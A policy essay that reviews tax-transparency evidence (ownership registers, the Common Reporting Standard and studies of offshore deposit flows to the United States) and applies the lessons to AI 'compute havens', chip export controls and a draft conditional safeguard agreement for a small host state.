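### The condition survives in the company registers

The British territories continued to use a version of the condition on another issue, company ownership. From 2013 Britain urged them to set up central registers of companies' real owners and open these to the public. Several replied that they would open their registers when public access became a global standard. This condition was even harder to meet than the Bahamian one of 2002, because it required a worldwide rule and set no date.

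Their argument had some merit. The Financial Action Task Force required governments to make ownership information available to the competent authorities, but not to publish it. Britain opened its own register in 2016, while the United States had no national register. The owner of a Cayman company who wanted privacy for ordinary reasons could have moved the company to Delaware.

In 2018 the British Parliament required the government to draft, by the end of 2020, an order imposing public registers on any overseas territory without one. Ministers later gave the territories until the end of 2023. The 2018 law did not cover the Crown dependencies of Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, but in 2019 all three promised to move towards public access in line with the European Union.

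The emerging standard then moved away from public access. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to ownership registers, because it interfered too much with privacy. The three Crown dependencies put their plans on hold. In 2025 the Cayman Islands opened its register to people who could show a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering. This was less than Parliament had wanted but more than the territories had originally offered. Morriss and Ku observe that the argument has largely shifted from whether registers should exist to whether they must be public.

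In August 2026 the United States decided to exempt domestic companies permanently from ownership reporting. The decision made a global standard of public registers even less likely, and gave territories that want to wait for such a standard another argument for doing so.

### Where American absence made a difference

Very few jurisdictions stayed out of the CRS because the United States did. Five of the 94 jurisdictions in the OECD's table were holding out in late 2014, and by May 2016 none was. At most, the American example helped to delay Panama's signing by making its demand for bilateral agreements more respectable. Perhaps Panama would have signed in 2014 if the United States had, but it had resisted exchange on request for years before the CRS existed, and it changed its position within days of a threat, while American policy stayed the same.

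The damage to legitimacy is easier to see. The G20 threatened Panama for rejecting a standard that one of its own members, the United States, had not adopted, and the EU wrote rules that let the United States pass. Small centres could reasonably call this unfair, but the complaint did not protect them from the penalties. It was more useful over company registers, where no comparable group of governments threatened to act and Britain hesitated to force its own territories to comply. By promising fully public registers only "when it becomes a global standard", the larger centres were able to go without them for more than a decade.

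## Did the money move to the United States?

Most small centres adopted the CRS although the United States had not. If the relocation argument of 2002 was right, some of their clients should have moved to American banks. Bank deposit data suggest that clients left many of the centres, but the evidence on how many went to the United States is much weaker.

### Measuring deposits across borders

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, collects figures on how much banks in one country owe to residents of another. An economist can see how much German residents hold in Hong Kong banks at the end of each quarter, but not who the depositors are or whether they have declared the money.

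Deposits rise and fall for many reasons, so most studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose French residents' deposits in Jersey fall by 5 per cent after Jersey changes its law, while their deposits in Sweden rise by 7 per cent. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the new law reduced the Jersey deposits by about 12 per cent. Researchers usually check that the two groups of deposits followed similar trends before the reform, but they can't rule out that something else made them diverge afterwards.

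The method can also exaggerate the effect of an agreement when clients can move their money between havens. Suppose French residents have $100 million in Switzerland and $100 million in Singapore, and only Switzerland agrees to share information. If they move $10 million to Singapore, Swiss deposits fall by 10 per cent and Singaporean deposits rise by 10 per cent. The method then gives an effect of 20 per cent, although French residents still have $200 million offshore. A researcher has to measure movement between havens separately to find out whether the money left them altogether.

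### After the agreements of 2009

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured the movement of money using unpublished BIS figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the owner's country. The figures run from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, a period that includes the havens' rush to sign agreements to exchange information on request, under threat from the G20.

"The End of Bank Secrecy?" found that when a haven signed an agreement with, for example, France, French deposits there fell by about 11 per cent compared with deposits that no agreement covered. Some of the deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had little reason to react. If tax evaders owned half the money, as the paper assumed, they withdrew about 22 per cent of their deposits. Most of the evaders' money therefore stayed where it was, perhaps because the risk of a request for information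 was small. The United States made only 894 requests under all its agreements between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Much of the money that moved went to other havens. Each additional agreement that France signed elsewhere raised French deposits by 1.2 per cent in havens that had no agreement with France, but did not raise them in havens that had one. Total deposits in the 18 havens that reported to the BIS stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011.

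The gains and losses of individual centres fit this pattern. Guernsey signed 19 agreements that met the standard and lost 15 per cent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 per cent. Jersey's banks lost roughly $100 billion and Hong Kong's gained about $65 billion. These comparisons are less reliable than the French example because Hong Kong would probably have grown anyway as Asia became richer.

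One recorded conversation shows how a client might choose where to move undeclared money. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009, somebody recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had committed to exchanging information with France. The money went back to France after the recordings became public.

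This is good evidence for the offshore centres' premise. Clients moved their money to places that had not signed, as the Bahamas had predicted, even though exchange on request exposed few of them. Earlier studies reviewed by Johannesen and Zucman and by later authors found that, after the EU's Savings Directive, depositors similarly moved money to havens it did not cover.

### American deposits under the CRS

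By 2016 nearly all havens had promised to adopt the CRS, so there were few left to move money to. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, asked whether the United States had taken the havens' place. Later studies cite the March 2020 revision of the paper.

The study uses public BIS data on deposits held by residents of 41 EU and OECD countries from the fourth quarter of 2014 to the third quarter of 2017. It compares deposits in six havens (Switzerland, Luxembourg, Hong Kong, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) with deposits in non-havens such as France, Canada and Australia. It excludes earlier years because FATCA was then changing where Americans kept their money, and later ones because of the US tax reform announced in late 2017.

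After a haven passed its CRS law, deposits there fell by 11.9 per cent relative to the comparison group. The six havens held $389 billion of these depositors' money on average, so the fall was worth about $46 billion. The fall was larger, at 27.9 per cent, for depositors from outside the EU. This makes sense because the Savings Directive had already covered EU residents' interest for a decade, so those who wanted to leave could have done so earlier.

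Deposits in the United States rose by an estimated 10.9 per cent relative to those in other non-havens after January 2016, when banks in the first group of countries began collecting data under the CRS. The increase was about $60 billion on an average of $551 billion. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, deposits rose by 15.8 per cent in the United States and by 4.9 per cent in the other non-havens, a difference of 10.9 percentage points.

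The American estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 22 per cent, so the increase could have been anything from zero to roughly $120 billion. The haven estimate is also imprecise, but its range of about $5 billion to $87 billion excludes zero.

Even that interval may be too narrow for the United States. The haven estimate draws on six places that changed their laws at different times, but the American one relies on one country and one date. Anything else that attracted foreign money to America in early 2016 would look like an effect of the CRS. An obvious candidate is the Federal Reserve's decision to raise interest rates in December 2015, after seven years near zero. Casi and colleagues checked that American GDP had not diverged from that of the comparison countries, but this would not rule out an effect of interest rates.

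In the same test on other financial centres, deposits did not rise significantly in Luxembourg, Guernsey, Hong Kong, Switzerland or Britain, all of which had adopted the CRS. This supports the interpretation that deposits rose in the United States because it stayed out, since a general move towards large or secretive centres should have benefited some of the others too. But the estimate for Britain was a rise of about 6 per cent, with much the same margin of error as the American estimate, so the data can hardly distinguish the United States from a large country that joined.

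The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the first, of August 2018, Casi and colleagues reported a fall of 14 per cent in havens and a rise of 9 per cent in the United States. They counted Macau as a haven and left out Switzerland and Luxembourg, whereas in the later version they left out Macau and included the other two. Both versions showed a fall in havens and a rise in the United States. In 2018 they also wrote that the money had not gone home, but they withdrew this claim in 2020, explaining that they lacked the data to study it directly.

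### Households, and the havens that joined late

BIS data normally combine households with companies and investment funds. *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) uses restricted figures that separate them for eight havens between 2014 and 2019. Households owned about 35 per cent of the foreign non-bank deposits in these havens, less than the half that Johannesen and Zucman had assumed belonged to tax evaders. If the share was similarly low in 2009, tax evaders must have reacted more strongly than the earlier study suggested.

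After a haven and a depositor's home country had both signed up to automatic exchange, household deposits fell by 28.5 per cent. Deposits of all non-banks fell by 12.5 per cent, close to what Casi and colleagues had found. Ordinary companies' deposits did not change significantly. Household withdrawals were an estimated $70 billion in the havens with available data and, by extrapolation, $119 billion in all the havens that report to the BIS. The effect lasted, whereas other researchers had found that the effect of exchange on request faded after 2010.

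Some of these households moved their money to havens that had not yet joined. Each further agreement that a country such as Germany made raised its households' deposits in a haven outside the system by 3.1 per cent. Allowing for this shifting reduces the estimated fall in participating havens to about 14 per cent, half the original figure. The same shifting did not appear in the larger sample that combines households with companies, so the result may not apply to every haven.

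In the raw figures, deposits from outside the havens fell by 24 per cent on average between 2014 and 2018. They fell by only 3 per cent in Panama and 6 per cent in Bahrain, the last two havens to reject automatic exchange, but by more than 70 per cent in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. At first sight, this is what the Bahamas had feared in 2002.

But these comparisons do not control for anything else. American depositors, who were subject to FATCA rather than the CRS, withdrew a particularly large amount from the Cayman Islands. Deposits grew by 50 per cent in Hong Kong and by 24 per cent in Malaysia, although both had promised in 2014 to join. A centre's decision about automatic exchange was evidently only one of the things that determined how much business it kept.

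The study cannot show whether money moved to the United States, because it classed the United States as an ordinary country and did not estimate a separate effect for it. It did find that automatic exchange worked better when more havens took part. This gives some support to the idea that a large centre outside the system weakens it, although the havens behind this result were much smaller than the United States.

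Economists at the IMF and the OECD have also found that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens (reviewed in Bomare and Collin, 2025, *When Bankers Become Informants*). There is fairly broad agreement that money left, but less on how much or why.

### Some of it went home

Deposit figures show that a balance has fallen, but not where the money went. Norway records every bank transfer across its border. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to follow money into Norway from 41 havens between 2014 and 2018.

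They concentrated on accounts held through a second haven, such as a Swiss account owned by a Norwegian's Cayman company, because this had been a common way to avoid earlier rules. Under the CRS, the Swiss bank should identify the company's Norwegian owner and report them. They compared transfers from these accounts with transfers from accounts whose owners were in the same haven as the bank, because a Swiss resident sending money to Norway from a Swiss account had no reason to react to the CRS.

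Transfers to Norway from the exposed accounts rose by up to 73 per cent when the haven enforced the CRS strictly, and did not rise when enforcement was weak. The 73 per cent is an increase in transfers, not the share of hidden money that returned to Norway, so we can't subtract it from the estimates of withdrawals. But it shows that some owners responded by bringing money back, which Casi and colleagues could not observe.

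The same study used BIS data to compare the countries that receive the information. Automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 26 per cent on average, and by almost twice as much for countries with highly digitised tax administrations as for those without. Clients seem to have considered whether their own government could use the data.

This suggests that business may not move only to places that stay out of the CRS. A haven that joins but does not check its banks may keep many of the clients it would have kept by refusing. The study acknowledges that strict havens may also differ from lax ones in other ways, but its results were similar when the richest countries were left out. For a centre competing with Delaware, a lax haven that has signed every agreement could be just as serious a rival.

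### What deposits leave out

Bank deposits are only a small part of offshore wealth. Johannesen and Zucman cite figures showing that foreigners held about a quarter of their money in Switzerland as deposits and the rest in shares and bonds. They thought it safe to assume that securities would respond as deposits did, since the agreements covered both. Bénétrix and colleagues found some support for this. After havens joined automatic exchange, their residents, who often invest on behalf of foreigners, held less in shares in countries that had also joined. But this doesn't show whether the same investors bought more shares through American brokers.

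Companies and trusts are a bigger problem. The BIS attributes an account to its immediate owner, so if an Italian holds a Jersey account through a Hong Kong company, the statistics show a Hong Kong depositor. In 2014, Johannesen and Zucman reported that almost a quarter of deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens.

When a foreigner holds a New York account through an American company or trust, the money does not appear as a foreign deposit. The $60 billion estimate may therefore miss much of the money that moved to the United States for secrecy.

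Casi and colleagues tried to measure parts of this. US deposits held by residents of 18 havens, including companies, rose by at least 17.7 per cent, or about $83 billion. Deposits that US residents held in other non-havens rose by 25.8 per cent, or $209 billion, which might mean that foreigners were using American companies to hold accounts elsewhere. They warned that these tests had no comparison group. An American firm opening a bank account in Germany for its own business would also have raised the second figure, so we should not add these sums to the $60 billion.

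Real estate is also missing. The CRS does not require anyone to report it, and other researchers have found that some owners of offshore money responded to automatic exchange by buying property abroad. Others obtained a new passport or residence so that banks would report them to the wrong country. Someone who withdraws deposits from Jersey to buy a flat in London has taken money out of the haven without moving it to the United States or complying any better with tax law.

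Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show how much wealth can escape reporting even where a financial centre has joined the reporting system. Bomare and Collin examined about 37,000 accounts belonging to some 4,500 customers. They estimated that for 81 per cent of the wealth owned by residents of participating countries, the duty to report fell on another firm, such as a trust company or investment adviser, rather than on the bank. Some of these firms had few owners or were based elsewhere, and so had less reason to report honestly.

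The bank reported about half of the remaining wealth, and gaps in the rules exempted another 32 per cent. For example, a bank does not have to report an older company account with less than $250,000 in it. The bank seems not to have reported the last 18 per cent, perhaps by mistake or perhaps because it had information missing from the study's data. It reported nearly all the money that people held in their own names.

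Company owners were about 10 per cent more likely to close their accounts after their country announced automatic exchange. Individuals tended to leave later, shortly before a reporting period began. The records cover only one bank and do not show where the departing clients went. But the study suggests that a well-advised client could often avoid a report without moving money out of the Isle of Man, which weakens the case that such clients had to move it to the United States.

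### The wider totals

Most governments publish very little of the data that the CRS has produced. The EU Tax Observatory's *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025) brings together totals from 16 countries, covering about 30 per cent of the wealth that banks reported worldwide in 2022. Household wealth reported from financial centres was at least 30 per cent lower than the Observatory's earlier estimates of the amount held there. A later brief, the International Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, puts the gap at about 40 per cent.

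Neither gap measures money that moved to the United States, because both are measured against wealth in centres that take part in the CRS. Either gap could come from accounts that banks failed to report or from errors in the estimates. CIJ News' *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025) reports that tax authorities could match 86 to 92 per cent of reported accounts to their own taxpayers, but far fewer of those held through companies.

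Estimates of total offshore wealth vary widely. The same article gives the EU Tax Observatory's figure of $11 trillion for households in 2022. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) gives $13.6 trillion for undeclared wealth alone. The network counts wealth as undeclared when one country's statistics show that it exists but no other country's statistics show an owner. That probably includes some wealth that owners have declared to tax authorities, because national investment surveys can miss declared accounts too.

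Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) found in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* that offshore wealth had stayed roughly stable as a share of world GDP since 2001, so people did not bring most of it home. Switzerland's share of that wealth fell, while the shares of Asian centres, Britain and the United States rose.

The American gain fits the relocation argument, but Britain and the main Asian centres, Hong Kong and Singapore, also gained, and they had adopted the CRS. A client who moved money from Switzerland to Singapore in 2018 would not have escaped automatic exchange. Growing wealth in Asia more likely explains much of that shift, and the size of the American financial market may explain some of the rest.

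Offshore wealth can remain stable even as owners declare more of it. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) estimates that owners failed to report more than 90 per cent of it before the reforms. Somebody who has since declared a Swiss account can leave the money there, and it will still count as offshore. The CRS could therefore have helped tax authorities a lot without reducing the total held offshore.

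### Money out and money in

We can compare the withdrawals with the estimated $60 billion increase in American deposits, but only as a rough check on scale, because none of the studies traced money from the havens to the United States. The table makes the generous assumption that as much of the American increase as possible came from the havens.

| Estimate of withdrawals | Money that left havens | Most that the American increase could explain | Least that remains unexplained |
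|---|---|---|---|
| Casi and colleagues: six havens, all non-bank depositors, 2014 to 2017 | $46 billion | $46 billion | None |
| Bénétrix and colleagues: households, extrapolated to all reporting havens, 2014 to 2019 | $119 billion | $60 billion | $59 billion, or 50 per cent |
| The same, using their lower estimate of 14 per cent | About $57 billion | About $57 billion | None |

The last row applies the 14 per cent estimate to the $416 billion that households held in the reporting havens. It probably shows how much money left the havens that joined better than the row above does, because it allows for shifting between havens. But the two studies cover different depositors and periods, so the close match with the American figure may be a coincidence.

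In the first row, the American increase is larger than the withdrawals, so at least $14 billion of the $60 billion, or 23 per cent, must have come from somewhere other than the six havens. It could have come from havens outside the sample, such as the Cayman Islands, or from people who had never hidden anything.

The unexplained share could also be far higher than the table shows. At the bottom of the American confidence interval, the CRS moved no money to the United States, and 100 per cent of the withdrawals remain unexplained in every row. Even if the $60 billion is right, some of the withdrawn money went to Norway and presumably to other home countries, and some went to havens that joined late. The estimates are so imprecise that the United States could have received anywhere from none to all of the withdrawn money.

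Some money probably did move to the United States, since the American estimate is positive in both versions of the paper and the statistics would miss many of the clients who most wanted secrecy. But for a small centre deciding whether to join, the destination mattered less than the loss. The Bahamas would have lost the same business whether its German clients took their money home or to Delaware. The destination mattered mainly to the German tax authorities, who would have recovered some tax if the money came home and possibly none if it went to Delaware.

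## Pressing AI compute havens when major powers host the most capacity

AI companies train and run their largest systems in data centres that contain tens of thousands of specialised chips. A government has most control over data centres on its own territory, where it can inspect the building, fine the operator or cut off the electricity. If only some governments impose safeguards, developers may take their work to a compute haven, a jurisdiction that hosts large AI computing capacity without the safeguards that other states require. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power.)

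A small state pressed to adopt safeguards could respond as the Bahamas did in 2002, by promising to act once its competitors had. Its largest competitor would be the United States, which has most of the world's AI capacity and whose companies design most AI chips.

### Why location matters

Some AI rules apply regardless of where the computers are. The European Union's AI Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, even those they trained elsewhere, and American export controls cover chips that buyers want to use abroad. But a government's rules for data centres and their customers mostly apply only within its borders.

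In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that data centre operators identify their customers, keep records of large jobs and refuse service to developers who break the rules. Operators already collect much of this information for billing. But the proposal would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

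A developer could move its training to another country without moving its staff. An engineer in London, for example, could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi. The World Bank describes compute as "highly tradable across borders", and Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a user of AI chips can "dial in remotely".

The amount of computation that training requires is a bigger obstacle. Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and several have used 10^26 as the threshold for the largest runs. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 100,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days, while 10,000 would take more than nine months. A compute haven therefore needs large data centres, plenty of electricity and a regular supply of new chips, as well as permissive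 laws.

### Could chip exporters close a haven?

The best-known argument that compute havens could not last rests on their need for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant.

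Belfield argued that states with AI rules would not tolerate an "insecure 'compute haven'". He asked why they would export chips to a place that undercut their security, regulation and competitiveness. They could refuse, because the companies that control the crucial steps in making the chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An importer could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because each new generation quickly makes the last one uncompetitive.

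This seems right when the target is a small importer. Its main alternative supplier would be China, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling does weaken export controls, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. But a small state that advertised a huge data centre to foreign developers would struggle to hide where its chips came from.

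The same threat would not work against the United States. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan could in theory cut off American developers. But Taiwan depends heavily on the United States for security, and Belfield attributed the exporters' co-operation partly to "alliance politics".

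Exporters have already used much of their leverage over China. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022, and China has continued to build AI capacity with older, smuggled and domestic chips. Belfield's agreement would let exporters offer to lift restrictions in return for safeguards, but he thought an agency made up of American allies, without China, was more likely.

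Belfield's argument also assumes that the exporters have rules for a haven to undercut. He wrote in September 2024, when Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report their largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order was no longer in force by the end of January 2025, which left no such federal rule for a small host to undercut.

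American companies may even want to use a compute haven for reasons unrelated to safety. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital, while limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition make it harder to build in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that American voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. Developers with large projects in the Gulf would probably oppose cutting off the region's chip supply. The tax record is also discouraging, since OECD governments tolerated bank secrecy in Luxembourg, Switzerland and Britain's own territories for decades.

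The United States came closest to Belfield's idea in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. According to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), some data centres in middle-tier countries would have needed extensive security measures to run the most advanced American models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that restricting countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) might push them towards Chinese technology. The Trump administration abandoned the framework a few months later.

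According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by December 2026 members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. They were responding partly to allegations that a Singapore-based data centre company had helped to supply restricted chips to China. They were concerned about who got the chips rather than the host country's safety rules. Stricter controls could therefore give the United States more power over small hosts without leading it to demand any safeguards on training.

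### Who has the capacity

Epoch AI, a research group, used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. In October 2026, it estimated that 72 per cent of the compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. About 18 per cent had gone to all other countries combined.

These figures are for chips supplied, but they are a good guide to present capacity because little of it comes from older chips. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

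The American share of compute seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, gives the United States 60 to 63 per cent of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's older estimates gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of large clusters in May 2025, and China 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will own about 15 per cent of world compute in 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent.

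| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: large clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI: chips supplied, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Europe 2031: forecast ownership, 2031 | About 69% | 15% | 16% |

The Chinese figures are especially uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 to 9 per cent of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a figure of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, around 16 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total, but this includes chips abroad that Chinese users reach remotely, so it does not measure only the capacity located in China.

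Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all five have data centres abroad. The US government can put pressure on these companies directly as well as on the governments that host their data centres, whereas it had less direct control over the foreign banks that FATCA covers.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia fall within the 18 per cent held by everyone else, but both plan to grow. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced large projects outside the United States, China and Europe, including projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. This is more than the 21 gigawatts it forecasts for Europe in 2031, though developers may never complete some of the largest projects.

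### What the main hosts require in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 that American rules have used, so it covers more models. But Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers' own compute figures and has no independent way to check them. A developer that trained a model abroad and never offered it in the EU would probably fall outside these duties.

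The United States has no comparable federal law. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a developer releases a new model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's "SI Force", a body for advanced AI, has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes the administration's approach as, in effect, requiring approval before release. If so, the government has an informal version of the licensing that the order ruled out, and could drop it without changing any law.

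California has a binding law, Senate Bill 53, but it does not create a licensing system. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places duties on their developers concerning catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

Congress may go further. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Two other bills, one in each chamber, would pause advanced AI development until a new department set safety rules. The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring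 expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

China regulates generative AI services, and Belfield mentioned a draft Chinese law that used a compute threshold. But a draft is not binding, and it is unclear whether China imposes any enforceable duty on training runs based on their size.

In 2024, Belfield described the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without an effective regime for advanced AI. They may have tightened their rules since, but binding duties on model developers are rare outside the largest powers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions with no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction except the EU required developers to evaluate their models. A small host that required these evaluations now would be well ahead of most of its peers and of the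 US federal government.

### What proposed agreements do about outsiders

Producers could begin Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement before importing states join. They could start with a registry of advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies. They would then audit who held the chips, add security features to new ones, and finally stop supplying states outside the agency. Belfield sets no date for these stages and no minimum number of members. An excluded state could regain access by adopting the safeguards, but he acknowledges that countries such as the UAE might resent the arrangement, as many states resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing the world into those with and without nuclear weapons.

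Petrie and colleagues propose building enforcement of the rules into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could verify what the chip was doing or stop it from breaking a rule. A group of states could set the rules jointly. Chips that missed a regular software update could stop working. A country that bought these chips would have to follow the rules even if it had signed no agreement, but a country that made its own chips could leave out the second processor.

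This system's start would depend on engineering rather than a treaty date. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips, a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few countries for much longer than this.

Other proposals in Ansari's survey include a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would cap the number of operations a chip could perform, and a conditional AI safety treaty whose members would verify each other's compliance. This verification could reassure members about each other, but they would learn little from it about a large host that stayed outside the treaty.

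Arms control offers precedents for making a treaty depend on ratification by the states that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. This requirement protects other states from acting alone, but it also lets any named state block the treaty. The United States and China are among the 44 and have not ratified, so the treaty is still not in force.

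### How far the comparison with tax goes

A depositor could move an undeclared account from Switzerland to Hong Kong within days, whereas a large data centre takes much longer to build. In the short term, a developer that dislikes one country's rules can go only where someone has enough spare chips, and most of those are in the United States. Over a few years, AI capacity is much more mobile, because companies can quickly shift the balance between countries by choosing where to put new chips. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 11 times larger in two years, and more than 90 per cent of it will have come from data centres and chips added in the meantime.

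Large data centres are also easier to find than bank accounts. Ansari notes that their electricity use reveals them and that infrared images can show their heat. But a foreign government that has found a data centre still doesn't know whether the chips are training AI or doing other work that uses a lot of power, such as climate simulations. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with about 95 per cent accuracy when the operator co-operates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise the work. It would therefore be far easier for a host to prove that it had a data centre than to prove that the customers there followed its rules.

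The United States has the most leverage over both tax transparency and AI compute. It used FATCA to get more data from foreign banks than its own banks report in return. It could similarly make chip sales to the Gulf conditional on safeguards there while leaving American developers under voluntary commitments. Small hosts would have some reason to call this protectionism, because it would send business to the United States.

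If France learns about its residents' accounts in Jersey, it can collect tax on them even if other French residents have accounts in Delaware. Some depositors will move their money to avoid the tax, as many did after 2009, but France keeps whatever it collects from the rest. A dangerous AI model, however, could do damage far from where a company trained it, so a country that has made its own data centres safe may still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere.

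Epoch AI's capacity figures give a rough idea of what partial agreement would achieve. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is proportional to the computing capacity that lacks safeguards. If every country except the United States and China adopted effective safeguards, and no work moved, the risk would fall by 18 per cent. If developers moved all the affected work to the United States, the risk would not fall at all. If the United States alone adopted the safeguards, and no work moved, the risk would fall by 72 per cent.

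Even 18 per cent might be too optimistic. If the main danger comes from the most powerful model, and an American company would have trained it anyway, safeguards elsewhere hardly matter. But some AI risks add up across hosts, as lost tax revenue does across havens. Criminals or foreign spies can steal a model from any data centre that protects it badly, so small host countries that tighten security at their data centres leave thieves fewer targets, even if other countries do nothing.

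### Drafting a small host's condition

Suppose a small state, "the host", has 2 per cent of the world's AI capacity. The chip-exporting countries, including the United States, ask it to impose safeguards on its large data centres. The host fears that developers will move to other countries, so it replies with a level-playing-field condition.

The host could settle in advance the points that the Bahamian letter left open:

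| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Duties from signature | The host registers every data centre that can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Operators identify their customers, report training runs above that size and meet security standards for stored models. |
| Duties that wait | Developers must pass a safety evaluation before releasing a model trained in the host with more than 10^26 operations. The host can block the release. |
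| Named competitors | The United States, China, the EU, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. |
| Equivalent duties | A competitor has a binding law in force that requires a similar evaluation for models of the same size and lets a public authority block release. Voluntary accords do not count. |
| Share of capacity | The waiting duties begin once named competitors with at least 75 per cent of world capacity have equivalent duties. |
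| Assessor | The host chooses one panel member, the exporters choose another, and those two choose a third. The panel decides by majority within 90 days of a request from either side. |
| Final date | On 1 January 2029 the waiting duties begin anyway, unless the host withdraws. If it does, the exporters may stop selling it advanced chips. |

The choice of assessor would be the hardest term to agree on. Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find a body that all the major powers would trust to inspect AI development. This panel would have an easier job, since it would only compare published laws and estimate capacity. It could not tell whether a competitor enforced its law, so a country could satisfy the condition by passing a law and letting its developers ignore it. The majority vote avoids the kind of veto that Luxembourg had under the EU's Savings Directive.

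The choice of 75 per cent matters because the threshold determines which countries have a veto. Suppose the EU has 5 per cent of world capacity, the UAE and Malaysia 2 per cent each, and Saudi Arabia 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI. The named competitors other than the United States then have a combined 20 per cent, so any threshold above that gives the United States a veto. Any threshold above 82 per cent also gives China one.

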